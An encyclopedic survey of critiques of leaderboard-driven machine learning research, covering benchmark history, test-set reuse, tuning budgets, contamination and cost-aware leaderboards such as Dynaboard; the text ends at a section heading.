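# Critiques of leaderboard-driven machine learning research, from the 2019–2021 papers to the Chatbot Arena dispute

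## What a leaderboard is and why machine learning came to depend on them

A leaderboard in machine learning is a public table that ranks models by their scores on a shared test or by the votes of people who compare their answers. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a model, learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell how good a model is by reading its code, so researchers measure its performance. For decades, these rankings have helped decide which methods other researchers copy and which papers reviewers accept. Between 2019 and 2021, some researchers objected that this practice rewarded small gains in score and neglected what people need from a model. Critics raised the objection again in 2025 against Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, where companies could test many models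 in private and publish the score of only one.

### How a ranking comes about

To build a filter that sorts email into spam and genuine mail, developers might collect 1,000 emails and have people label each one. They train a model on 800 of the labeled emails, adjusting it until its own labels mostly match the correct ones. These 800 are the training data. The other 200 are the test set, which the developers keep away from the model until training is over. A model that had memorized the training data would label all 800 emails correctly but might still fail on new mail, so the developers use the test set to check how well it labels emails it hasn't seen.

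The metric is the rule for turning answers into a score. The simplest metric is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Suppose model A labels 184 of the 200 test emails correctly and model B labels 178 correctly. A scores 92%, B scores 89%, and A ranks first. The scores are comparable because both models labeled the same emails and were scored by the same metric.

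A benchmark is such a fixed task, together with its data and scoring rule, used to compare models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, count the public leaderboard as part of the benchmark, but it helps to keep the two words apart because a leaderboard can also rank models without a fixed test. The state of the art, or SOTA, is the best score reported so far on a benchmark. In the example, it is 92% until somebody reports 93%.

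Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a test score is a sound estimate of performance on new cases. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be a random sample of the cases the model will be used on, and there must be enough of them. A score of 92% on 200 emails has a standard error of about two percentage points, so A's lead over B could be partly luck. Any larger claim, such as that A is better at understanding email in general, needs further assumptions that cannot be established from the score.

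### From shared tasks to public leaderboards

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes the earliest machine learning benchmark. In 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs scanned 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers, and Highleyman mailed the data on punch cards to researchers who asked for it. Woody Bledsoe trained a method on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other 10 and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at another company, used the same split and got 41.7% wrong. Few people used the data, and the practice of comparing methods on a shared dataset lapsed.

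Testing on shared data came back because American funders had grown wary of artificial intelligence by the mid-1980s, after it had often promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, responded in 1986 with a speech recognition program in which every group worked on the same recordings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared the data, and Wayne judged success by performance on it. The linguist Kenneth Church, whom Hardt and Recht quote, called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". He also noticed that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

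In 1992 Wayne and Donna Harman started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which did for search what the earlier program had done for speech. According to NIST's *A Brief History of TREC*, the first round had two tasks, two gigabytes of text and 50 search topics, and was open to groups without DARPA money. Language Log's *TREC* counts 11 tracks in the 2025 edition. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) has run similar yearly campaigns for translation since 2006. In these campaigns, the organizers set a task and a deadline, groups submit their systems' output, and everyone meets to compare results.

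Unlike a contest, a leaderboard has no deadline. Yann LeCun kept an early one on his personal website for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits released in 1998. In February 1999 its entries ranged from a simple linear method with a 12% error rate to a neural network with 0.7%. The ImageNet challenge, held every year from 2010 to 2017, combined a contest with a standing benchmark on a much larger scale. Contestants trained their models on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and sent their labels for the test photographs to a server. The organizers withheld the correct labels in every year after the first, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In 2012 a deep neural network now known as AlexNet won with an error rate of 16.4%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. By the next year the vast majority of entries used networks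 of the same type.

The equivalent for language was GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine existing English tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Research groups ran their models on the test items and uploaded the answers to a website, which scored each task and ranked the models by their unweighted average. The top score on the early leaderboard was 68.9. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how the field came to treat GLUE and its successor as a general marker of progress.

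In July 2019, a little over a year after GLUE appeared, the best model scored 88.4, above the 87.1 that GLUE's makers had estimated for people without special training. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress and replaced it with eight harder tasks, on which people scored 89.8 and the best baseline model 71.5. To keep developers from fitting their models to the hidden test answers, the organizers allowed only two submissions a day and six a month. Wang and colleagues did not think that machines now understood English better than people. On a separate set of sentence pairs, which GLUE used for analysis and not for ranking, models scored 0.42 on a correlation scale, compared with 0.80 for people.

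By early 2024, the website Papers with Code listed 11,470 leaderboards with 70,559 entries, according to *LEGOBench* (2024). Coursera notes that the site closed in July 2025. Niels Rogge of the AI company Hugging Face has since been rebuilding it with AI agents that read papers and fill in the tables.

### What leaderboards did well

The most obvious benefit of leaderboards was that they made results comparable. David Aha began collecting datasets as a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, and put them online in 1987. He wanted to test his own algorithms against a rival's on the same data, and thought it ridiculous that no service existed for this. If the test is large enough, even small differences can be meaningful. The top two entries in the 2014 ImageNet contest had error rates of 6.66% and 7.32%, and Russakovsky and colleagues found the difference significant at the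 99.9% level.

Leaderboards were also easy to enter. A newcomer needed no data of their own and no reputation, because the server scored every submission by the same rule. Andrew Howard, who entered ImageNet under the name of his one-man firm, came fourth in 2014 with 8.1% errors, just behind a team from Microsoft Research. A year earlier, one of the two-person teams included a high-school student and received a score despite getting 82% wrong. ImageNet drew 21 teams in its first three years combined and 36 in 2014 alone. The server was free, but entrants still had to pay to train their models. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains on GLUE to larger models, more computing power and more data, along with new methods, and few newcomers could pay for the first three.

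Leaderboards also recorded progress over time, which let a funder or a student see at a glance whether a field was moving. The winning ImageNet entry had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010, and later winners reduced it to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). An answer counts as an error here if the right label is not among the model's five best guesses. A trained person's error rate on the same task is about 5%. The organizers ended the classification contest after 2017. This record does not prove that the contest caused the progress, and the survey *Academic competitions* (2023) treats the challenge as a catalyst and a test bed for methods that had other origins.

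Because the numbers were so easy to read, people began to use them for decisions. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that state-of-the-art performance became a key factor in peer review, and an author with a new algorithm was expected to show that it beat the best earlier score. Complaints about this are older than most leaderboards. At a machine learning conference in 1995, Lorenza Saitta attacked Aha's collection because it let researchers publish dull papers, each with a small variation on a known algorithm and a small but significant gain. Later critics used the term "SOTA-chasing" for research whose main aim is to beat the best reported score.

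### Goodhart's law and two different worries

Goodhart's law is the usual shorthand for what can go wrong with leaderboards. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks adopted monetary statistics as targets and the statistics stopped being reliable. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, argue that machine learning is unusually exposed to the law because training a model consists of improving a number. Critics of leaderboards use the law to make two complaints that need different remedies.

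One complaint is that the score stops measuring the skill it was meant to measure. Suppose the developers of a spam filter try 500 versions against the same 200 test emails and keep the best. Their score climbs to 96%, but the filter does no better on new mail than before, because the chosen version happens to suit those particular emails. A score that was valid for the first few models can "wear off", as *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) puts it, once developers start aiming to raise it.

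Hardt and Recht calculate how far test scores can stray from true performance when a test set is reused. Let *n* be the number of test items and *k* the number of models. If developers fix all *k* models before seeing any scores, the largest gap grows no faster than √(log *k* / *n*). If they can use each score to design the next model, the gap can reach the order of √(*k* / *n*). With 10,000 items and 1,000 models, and ignoring constants, these expressions are about 0.03 and 0.32, respectively.

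Selecting models by their test scores produces the larger gap. If 1,000 "models" label every test email by coin toss, nearly half of them will beat 50% by luck. A majority vote among only those models will score well above 50% on the test set, but it will fall back to 50% on new mail because the models have learned nothing about email.

In practice the damage to fixed test sets was milder. Researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures, by the same procedure as the originals, and ran years' worth of published models on them. Every model was less accurate on the new tests, so the original scores had overstated how well the models would do on new images. But models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. In the essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt concludes that these benchmarks produced reliable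 rankings but not reliable scores. He does not extend this conclusion to language models. They train on huge amounts of web text that may contain material close to the test, and a worse model can then rank higher because its training data better prepared it for the test.

The other complaint is that the score measures a skill that users do not need. Even if A would still score 92% and B 89% on new mail, B could be the better choice. Of A's 16 mistakes, 12 are genuine emails that it threw away, compared with only 2 of B's 22. B's other mistakes are advertisements that it let through. Someone waiting for a job offer would therefore be better off with B, the model in second place. So would a user whose phone is too slow to run A, since accuracy does not account for speed or cost. Fresh test emails would expose an inflated score, but the metric would still give a lost job offer the same weight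 as an unwanted advertisement.

Both complaints first arose over fixed test sets, which have correct answers written in advance, so anyone who repeats the test on the same model should get much the same score. A leaderboard built on votes, such as Chatbot Arena, has no answer key. Users ask whatever they like, compare two models' answers side by side and pick the one they prefer, and the site derives a ranking from many such choices. New questions arrive every day, which makes them harder to memorize, and voters can reward qualities that no answer key covers, such as tone or clarity. But the ranking depends on who votes, what they ask and which models the site shows them, and an outsider cannot rerun the test. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists selective reporting and tuning toward raters' preferences among the ways a benchmark score loses its meaning, and both are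 possible on a leaderboard built on votes.

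## 2019: doubts about whether a higher score meant a better method

In October 2018 Google introduced BERT, a language model that set a new state of the art on GLUE. BERT uses the Transformer, a neural network design that copes well with very large amounts of text. Google first trained the model on unlabeled text, a stage called pre-training, and then adjusted it to each task with a much smaller set of labeled examples. Other groups followed the same recipe with more text and more computing power. *Current Issues with Transfer Learning in NLP* (2019) puts the cost of training one successor, XLNet, at around $250,000, for a gain over BERT of only 1–2% on three out of four datasets. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.)

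### Ideas, data and computing power

In a blog post of June 30, 2019, *How the Transformers Broke NLP Leaderboards*, the computational linguist Anna Rogers objected that leaderboards ranked models only by score, without accounting for the data, computing power and training time behind it. Suppose one lab finds a better way to pre-train a model but has only a modest amount of text, while another runs last year's method on ten times as much. The second lab may well rank first, and readers of the leaderboard will credit its method. Rogers argued that it "is NOT research news" that more data and computing power produce a better score.

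Researchers, unlike users, need to know whether a model is good because of a clever idea or an expensive training run, since they have to decide which idea to build on. Later work on BERT suggests that the worry was justified. *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP* (2023) re-examines BERT's lead over two older models, ELMo and GPT-1. The older models did about as well as BERT or better when researchers tuned them as carefully and compared all three under similar conditions. Much of BERT's apparent lead may therefore have had little to do with its design.

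Two other papers of 2019 examined the computing resources behind the scores. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, estimated the emissions from training several language models. Its most quoted estimate was that an automated search for the best Transformer design had emitted several times as much carbon dioxide as a car does over its lifetime. Patterson and colleagues at Google calculated in 2021 that this overstated the emissions of the search, as Google had actually run it, by a factor of 88. Strubell and colleagues also went through the records of one of their own projects and counted 4,789 training runs, which had taken about 27 years of processor time in total. This less famous figure is more relevant to leaderboards, because readers of the resulting paper saw the final model's score but not the amount of training behind it.

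In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues described the cost of a result as proportional to *E* × *D* × *H*, where *E* is the cost of running the model on one example, *D* is the size of the training data and *H* is the number of training runs with different settings. They asked researchers to publish this "price tag" and to treat efficiency as a goal alongside accuracy. In 2020 Ethayarajh and Jurafsky extended the complaint to other things that users need and leaderboards leave out.

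### The best of how many tries?

The number of training runs affects a model's published score as well as its cost. Before training, developers must choose the model's hyperparameters, which are settings such as how strongly it reacts to each mistake. They don't know the best values in advance, so they train the model many times with different ones and compare the results on a validation set, a portion of the labeled data kept separate from both the training data and the test set. Then they run the version that did best on the test set and publish its score. Because that score comes from the best of several tries, a team that can afford more tries will tend to publish a higher one.

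Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report how the best validation score depends on the number of tries. Suppose a team has run *B* trials with randomly chosen hyperparameters and sorted the validation scores from the lowest, *v*₁, to the highest, *v*_B. What best score should another team expect if it can afford only *n* trials? A random trial scores no more than *v*ⱼ with probability *j*/*B*, ignoring ties. All *n* trials stay at or below *v*ⱼ with probability (*j*/*B*)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that they all stay at or below the next lower score leaves the probability that the best of them is exactly *v*ⱼ. The expected best score is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its probability:

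expected best after *n* trials = Σ *v*ⱼ × [(*j*/*B*)ⁿ − ((*j* − 1)/*B*)ⁿ], with *j* running from 1 to *B*

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had derived the same kind of expected best score a year earlier. The calculation uses trials the team has already run, so it requires no further training.

Suppose two methods have four trials each. Method A is steady and scores 80, 81, 82 and 83. Method B depends heavily on its settings and scores 60, 70, 80 and 90. With three trials, B misses its top score every time with probability (3/4)³, or 27/64, so its best score is 90 with probability 37/64. The best is 80 with probability 19/64, 70 with probability 7/64 and 60 with probability 1/64. B's expected best score is therefore 84.4.

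| Trials (*n*) | Expected best, method A | Expected best, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| 3 | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| 4 | 82.6 | 86.2 |

A leaderboard would show 90 for B and 83 for A, but someone who can run only one or two trials should still choose A. The example also shows that a score can rise with the number of tries while the method stays the same. Critics of Chatbot Arena made the same point in 2025 about companies that tested many private variants.

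Dodge and colleagues found the same reversal with real models. They ran 50 trials each of two methods that sort sentences from film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. Logistic regression, a simple method based on word counts, had the higher expected accuracy with up to about ten trials. With more trials, a neural network overtook it. The best scores were close, at 39.8% and 40.5%.

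Another case concerned ELMo, a pre-trained model whose output other models can use as a starting point. An earlier paper had recommended applying ELMo to new tasks without training it further. Dodge and colleagues reached the same conclusion for time budgets between about six hours and a day. With ten days, further training gave better results, and with less than two hours, leaving ELMo out worked best.

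They also estimated how much tuning it took to reach published scores. Matching the reported result of BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model, took 55 trials, or about 18 days on a graphics processor. The BiDAF paper had not described how its developers tuned the model. On another benchmark, a newly proposed model needed 20 trials to reach its published score, while the simplest of its rivals needed two. With a large tuning budget, all the models on that benchmark did substantially better than the new model's paper had reported.

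Dodge and colleagues drew up a checklist of such details and applied it to 50 randomly chosen papers from a leading language conference in 2018. None reported everything on the list. While 74% gave at least some of the best settings, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range of values searched.

The formula has limits, some of which Dodge and colleagues point out. It assumes random trials, whereas many researchers tune by hand and learn from each result. An equal number of trials also does not guarantee a fair comparison, since people who know a method well will search a narrower and better range. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that for more than one trial the formula gives too low an answer on average, because it in effect allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Their alternative takes every possible set of *n* different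 trials and averages the best scores. In the example above, this gives 82.3 for A and 83.3 for B after two trials, so B is ahead one trial sooner. In a simulation based on real results, the original formula gave the wrong winner for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. The correction affects where two curves cross, but not the argument that a best score means little without the number of tries.

### Two audits of published progress

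Researchers across a field can report steady gains while making little progress if they tune each new method heavily and barely tune the older methods they compare it with. Two audits checked for this problem in particular fields.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tested recommendation systems, which suggest products or films based on people's past choices. They took 18 neural-network methods from recent papers at leading conferences and tried to reproduce each with the original code and data. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They then compared those seven with simple, carefully tuned older methods, such as recommending whatever customers with similar tastes had chosen. The simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh did better but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In a larger follow-up,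 *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) reproduced 12 neural methods published between 2015 and 2018 and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of them.

The other audit dealt with metric learning, in which a model learns to judge how similar two pictures are, for instance whether they show the same species of bird. Papers from the previous four years often reported more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim noted that many of these comparisons were unfair. Some papers had combined a new method with a stronger neural network than the one used for the old results, and some had used the test set to choose their settings. The three researchers tested old and new methods with the same network, image processing and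 automated search for settings, and kept the test set out of the search. On three standard collections of pictures, the newer methods were at most marginally better.

These results are strong evidence about the two fields because the auditors compared the methods under the same conditions, but they do not show that leaderboards in general recorded false progress. In both fields, researchers typically ran the comparisons themselves and chose which competing methods to include and how to tune them. A server with a hidden test set, such as the one for ImageNet, scores entries independently of the researchers, but it does not equalize the effort that goes into each entry.

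### New tests for old benchmarks

Even a hidden or carefully handled test set may become less reliable when thousands of researchers use it for years. Two studies from 2019 checked how much this had happened in practice, and their results were more reassuring than those of the audits.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using fresh images from the original sources. These sets were large enough to keep the sampling error to about one percentage point.

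Models from a decade of research lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%. On ImageNet, counting only each model's first guess, the leader dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. For the best models, the loss was about as large as the gain from five years of research. Yet the ranking hardly changed. The leading ImageNet model came third on the new test, the fourth-place model came first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

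Overfitting by reuse should have left a different pattern. Researchers had designed the later models after years of feedback from the same test images. If the higher scores came from fitting those images, the later models should have lost the most on new ones, and the gains of recent years should have shrunk or disappeared. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On ImageNet, a straight line described the results well:

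new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A five-point improvement on the old test therefore corresponded to about 5.5 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.69, it corresponded to more than eight points.

Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to slightly harder pictures. For their new ImageNet test, they had asked at least ten online workers per image whether it showed the object. They then assembled two further test sets from images that more of the workers had recognized. Compared with the original test, the models averaged 2.1 points better on the most easily recognized images and 11.8 points worse on the main new set. The labels were correct in both sets, so a seemingly minor choice about which pictures to include shifted accuracy by about 14 points. This result does not rule out every kind of overfitting, because if reusing the original test had inflated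 all scores by the same amount, the models' order and the slope would look much the same.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared models' scores on two parts of the test data in 120 contests on the website Kaggle, the busiest of which had more than 35,000 submissions. In a typical contest, Kaggle randomly divides the test items into a public and a private part. Contestants can submit many times and see their score on the public part, but only the private part decides who wins. Because the split is random, both parts should be equally hard, so a model that does clearly better on the public part has probably been fitted to it.

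In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores mostly differed by no more than two points on average, and either was equally likely to be higher. Five contests had larger gaps, and each had very few test items, test data from only a handful of people, or a split that was not truly random. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four busiest contests, the scores differed by up to about one point. A stricter statistical test showed more gaps than chance alone would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but its effect was small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test items to guard against it.

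They deliberately left out changes in rank. When hundreds of contestants have nearly the same score, tiny random differences can move someone many places even without overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) credits them with showing that public scores predicted the final order, a stronger claim than their analysis supports. The work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet provides better evidence about rank order.

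### The Ladder

One possible explanation for why so much test-set reuse did so little damage comes from *The Ladder* (2015), in which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a way for competition organizers to limit what contestants can learn from the leaderboard. The organizer fixes a step, say two percentage points. If a team's new submission beats its best published score by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. If not, the old score stays, and the team learns only that it did not improve enough.

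This stops the coin-toss attack, which works only if the attacker can see which random submissions beat 50%. With 1,000 submissions and a test set of 10,000 emails, those that beat 50% typically do so by about half a percentage point. The Ladder displays 50% for the first submission, and it is very unlikely that any later one reaches the 52% needed to change the display. The attacker therefore sees 50% every time and can't tell which submissions to combine.

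The method doesn't show real improvements smaller than the step, and it needs a large test set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that keeping the error below *ε* takes on the order of *M*/*ε*³ test items, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *M* is the number of accounts a contestant controls. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many items, and someone with ten accounts can do as much harm as ten contestants.

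Neither ImageNet nor CIFAR-10 used the Ladder, but Blum and Hardt noted that researchers may follow a similar rule without meaning to. They tend to ignore small differences and build on a new method only when it clearly beats the best earlier one, so little information about the test set reaches the next design. Recht and colleagues discuss another explanation, that the models were too similar to one another to exploit the quirks of the test images, but they could not determine from their data which explanation was right.

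Newer benchmarks may have less of this protection, because many report separate scores for a range of tasks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies the case where users can weight these scores as they like and the organizer wants to report the best model so far for every weighting. Over a certain range, the extra test data needed to allow for repeated submissions grows exponentially with the number of criteria scored. In that case, attending only to clear improvements is not enough to explain why a benchmark stays reliable.

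### Do rankings of language models survive fresh tests?

Language models add the problem of contamination, which occurs when the web text that developers use for training contains test questions. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on a new set of similar problems that researchers wrote.

Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested whether contamination changes the order of models in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They used the answers of 47 public models to 3,691 questions from four benchmarks, including GSM8K, with each question asked in its original wording and as a paraphrase. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorized the original will do worse on the paraphrase.

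The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means the same order. No model moved more than three places. With newly written questions instead of paraphrases, the correlation was still 0.972. To check that their method could detect cheating, Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One of these fell 17 places on the paraphrased version of GSM8K. Ordinary models kept their places because memorization had raised their scores by similar amounts. In a simulation, the order changed noticeably only when half the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 percentage points on half the questions. Only one real model showed an advantage that large, on one benchmark. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that paraphrasing lowered scores but left the order of models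 largely intact.

However, most of the models in Xiao and Cheng's sample date from 2023 and 2024, and contamination appears to have worsened since. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looks at newer base models, which have been pre-trained but haven't gone through the later stages of training. Across 20 benchmarks, some of these models could reproduce entire test questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

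This correction is harsher than paraphrasing, since a model may have memorized a question it could also have solved. The changes in rank therefore do not prove that the original order was wrong, but they show that some recent models have memorized much more of the tests than others. Xiao and Cheng found that such unequal memorization could change a ranking.

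## 2020: the argument that leaderboards ignore the user's needs

Fresh tests and fair tuning can show whether a score is reliable, but not whether the model suits a particular user. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) used economics to compare what leaderboards reward with what practitioners (people who build or study language technology) get out of a model.

### The leaderboard as a consumer

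In economics, utility is the benefit that a consumer gets from a good, and a utility function expresses it as a number. If someone assigns 10 units to two apples and 8 to an orange, they prefer the apples by 2 units. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat models as goods and practitioners as their consumers. A practitioner's utility depends on several properties of a model, such as accuracy, speed and energy use, and practitioners differ in how much they care about each. One may prefer a large version of BERT that is 95% accurate, while another may prefer a smaller version that is 90% accurate.

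They also treat the leaderboard as a consumer. They admit that this is unorthodox, since a leaderboard is inanimate and could just as well count as a product that practitioners use. But a product has no utility function, and they needed one for the leaderboard to compare with the practitioner's. The leaderboard's ranking partly reveals its function. A higher-ranked model provides more utility than a lower-ranked one, and nothing else about a model matters. If leaderboards served practitioners perfectly, the two functions would be identical.

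Nobody knows the exact shape of a practitioner's utility function, so the argument assumes only that improving one property of a model, with the others unchanged, never makes a practitioner worse off. This assumption is hard to dispute, but it shows only that leaderboard rankings can differ from users' preferences, not how often they do.

Suppose three models sort messages by topic. An archivist wants to sort a million old letters on a server overnight, and an app developer wants to sort new messages on people's phones. Both gain one unit of utility from each percentage point of accuracy. The archivist loses half a unit for every gigabyte of memory the model uses and half a unit for every 100 milliseconds of latency, the time the model takes to answer. The developer loses 10 units per gigabyte and 5 per 100 milliseconds.

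| Model | Accuracy | Size | Latency | Leaderboard | Archivist | App developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 92% | 2 GB | 200 ms | 1st | 90.0 (1st) | 62.0 (3rd) |
| Medium | 90% | 0.6 GB | 60 ms | 2nd | 89.4 (2nd) | 81.0 (2nd) |
| Small | 85% | 0.1 GB | 10 ms | 3rd | 84.9 (3rd) | 83.5 (1st) |

The archivist can simply follow the leaderboard, but the developer should read it from the bottom up.

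### Rank, cost and robustness

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe three differences between the two kinds of utility function. First, a practitioner benefits from any gain in accuracy, while a leaderboard's utility is a step function that rewards a gain only if the model moves up in rank. If Small improves from 85% to 88%, the developer gains three units of utility, but Small is still third. If Medium improves by slightly more than two points, it takes first place.

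Ethayarajh and Jurafsky illustrate the effect on research with a task where a simple method based on short word sequences scores 78%, an older type of neural network 81% and a BERT-based model 92%. Many users would be happy with a light model that scores about 85%, but researchers have little reason to build one for the leaderboard. By the strict definition, such a model would still gain something by taking second place, so the example works only if second place is worth little. They also point out that most models on the well-known SNLI leaderboard were large and more than 85% accurate. This is weak evidence about what researchers build, because those with a small, less accurate model may not have submitted it.

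The second difference is that most leaderboards in effect ignore size, energy use, training time and latency, all of which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky count as reducing a model's value to the user. If the makers of Large halved its latency, the developer would gain five units, but the ranking would stay the same. In an extreme case, the top model is useless to most practitioners. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, set the state of the art on several tasks, but its 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) made it too big for most researchers to reproduce. Outsiders could use it only through an online service with restricted access.

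Developers still built more efficient models. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and kept 97% of BERT's language ability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge this and claim only that such models would attract more interest if leaderboards rewarded them too.

The third difference is robustness. Practitioners benefit if a model handles misleading input and text unlike its training data well, and if it works equally well for all groups of people. A typical leaderboard rewards none of this unless it affects the test score. Exceptions included StereoSet, which ranked language models by how free they were of bias, and SuperGLUE, which had a test for gender bias.

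### Reporting costs and letting users choose

Practitioners want different things, so no single ranking can suit them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore proposed that leaderboards require developers to report figures such as model size, training time, latency and energy use. Dodge and colleagues had asked researchers to publish such details voluntarily, but developers have little reason to do so unless someone requires it. Conferences could also require it, but developers often submit a model to a leaderboard before writing a paper about it, and a leaderboard puts all the figures in one place.

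With these figures, a website could let visitors hide models above a certain size and rank the rest by their own weighting of the properties. Smaller labs that can't afford to train the most accurate model could still compete on efficiency.

Building a leaderboard for a whole group, such as makers of multiplayer games who need fast answers, requires estimating what the group wants. One way is to ask people how much they would pay for a model with a latency of 200 milliseconds, and how much more for one with a latency of 100. Another is to infer their preferences from the models they use. The second method is difficult in practice because companies rarely publish usage figures and people often choose without knowing all the options.

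### Dynaboard and the price of a gigabyte

A year later, a team from Facebook AI and Stanford that included Ethayarajh built such a leaderboard. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, describe a platform to which developers upload the model itself instead of its answers. The platform runs every model on the same kind of hardware and measures five things:

- performance on the task;
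- throughput, the number of examples processed per second;
- memory use;
- fairness, the share of answers that stay the same when the software swaps words such as "he" and "they" or replaces a name with one more common in another ethnic group;
- robustness, the share that stay the same after typing errors and small changes of wording.

To combine these into one number, the Dynascore, the platform needs an exchange rate, such as how many gigabytes of memory are worth one point of performance. Ideally, the rate would come from users, but Ma and colleagues had no data on users' preferences. They instead inferred the rate from the submitted models, on the theory that these show how developers trade one property against another.

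The calculation first turns each measure into something users want more of, so that memory used becomes memory saved. It then sorts the models by performance and compares each with the next one down. The difference in memory divided by the difference in performance gives a number of gigabytes per point, and the average over all neighboring pairs is the exchange rate:

exchange rate = average of |*M*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ₊₁| / |*P*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ₊₁|

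Here *P*ᵢ is the performance of the model in place *i*, and *M*ᵢ is its value on the measure being converted, such as memory saved. The platform divides each measure by its exchange rate to convert it to points of performance, then takes a weighted average. By default, performance has half the weight and the other four measures have one eighth each.

Ma and colleagues' figures for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, show how this works for memory:

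| Model | Performance | Memory used (GB) | GB per point, compared with the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 4.80 | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa | 73.74 | 4.14 | 9.11 |
| T5 | 73.20 | 9.06 | 2.71 |
| ALBERT | 70.61 | 2.04 | 2.11 |
| BERT | 68.71 | 6.04 | 0.28 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 1.69 | 0.04 |
| Same answer every time | 35.93 | 1.07 | – |

The average is about 2.4 gigabytes per point, so a gigabyte is worth about 0.4 points. More than half of the total comes from one pair, RoBERTa and T5, which perform almost equally well but differ greatly in memory use. Without that pair, a gigabyte would be worth about 0.9 points. RoBERTa also performs better than T5 while using less memory, so the pair shows no trade-off between performance and memory. Ma and colleagues knew of such cases and handled them with an extra assumption, which amounts to ignoring the sign of the difference. They describe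 the resulting rates as a starting point that users should adjust.

Users do this by changing the weights. Doubling memory's share of the weight doubles each gigabyte's effect on the score. With the default weights, memory and throughput made little difference. T5 used 4.3 gigabytes more memory than DeBERTa, which lowered its score by about 0.2 points, while its weaker performance lowered it by 1.4. DeBERTa came first on all four of the platform's tasks, and the models ranked in roughly the same order as on SuperGLUE, except that T5 was much lower. When Ma and colleagues divided the weight among performance, throughput and memory, FastText, a small and fast older method, rose from last place to third on sentiment analysis, though DeBERTa still came first.

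Performance gets half the weight by default because equal weights would favor useless models that need few computing resources. Even so, FastText ranked below a program that always gives the same answer, despite scoring 17 points higher on performance. The program scores 100 for both fairness and robustness because its answer never changes. Ma and colleagues admitted that their fairness measure was imperfect but preferred it to having none.

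### Reiter's complaint about the score itself

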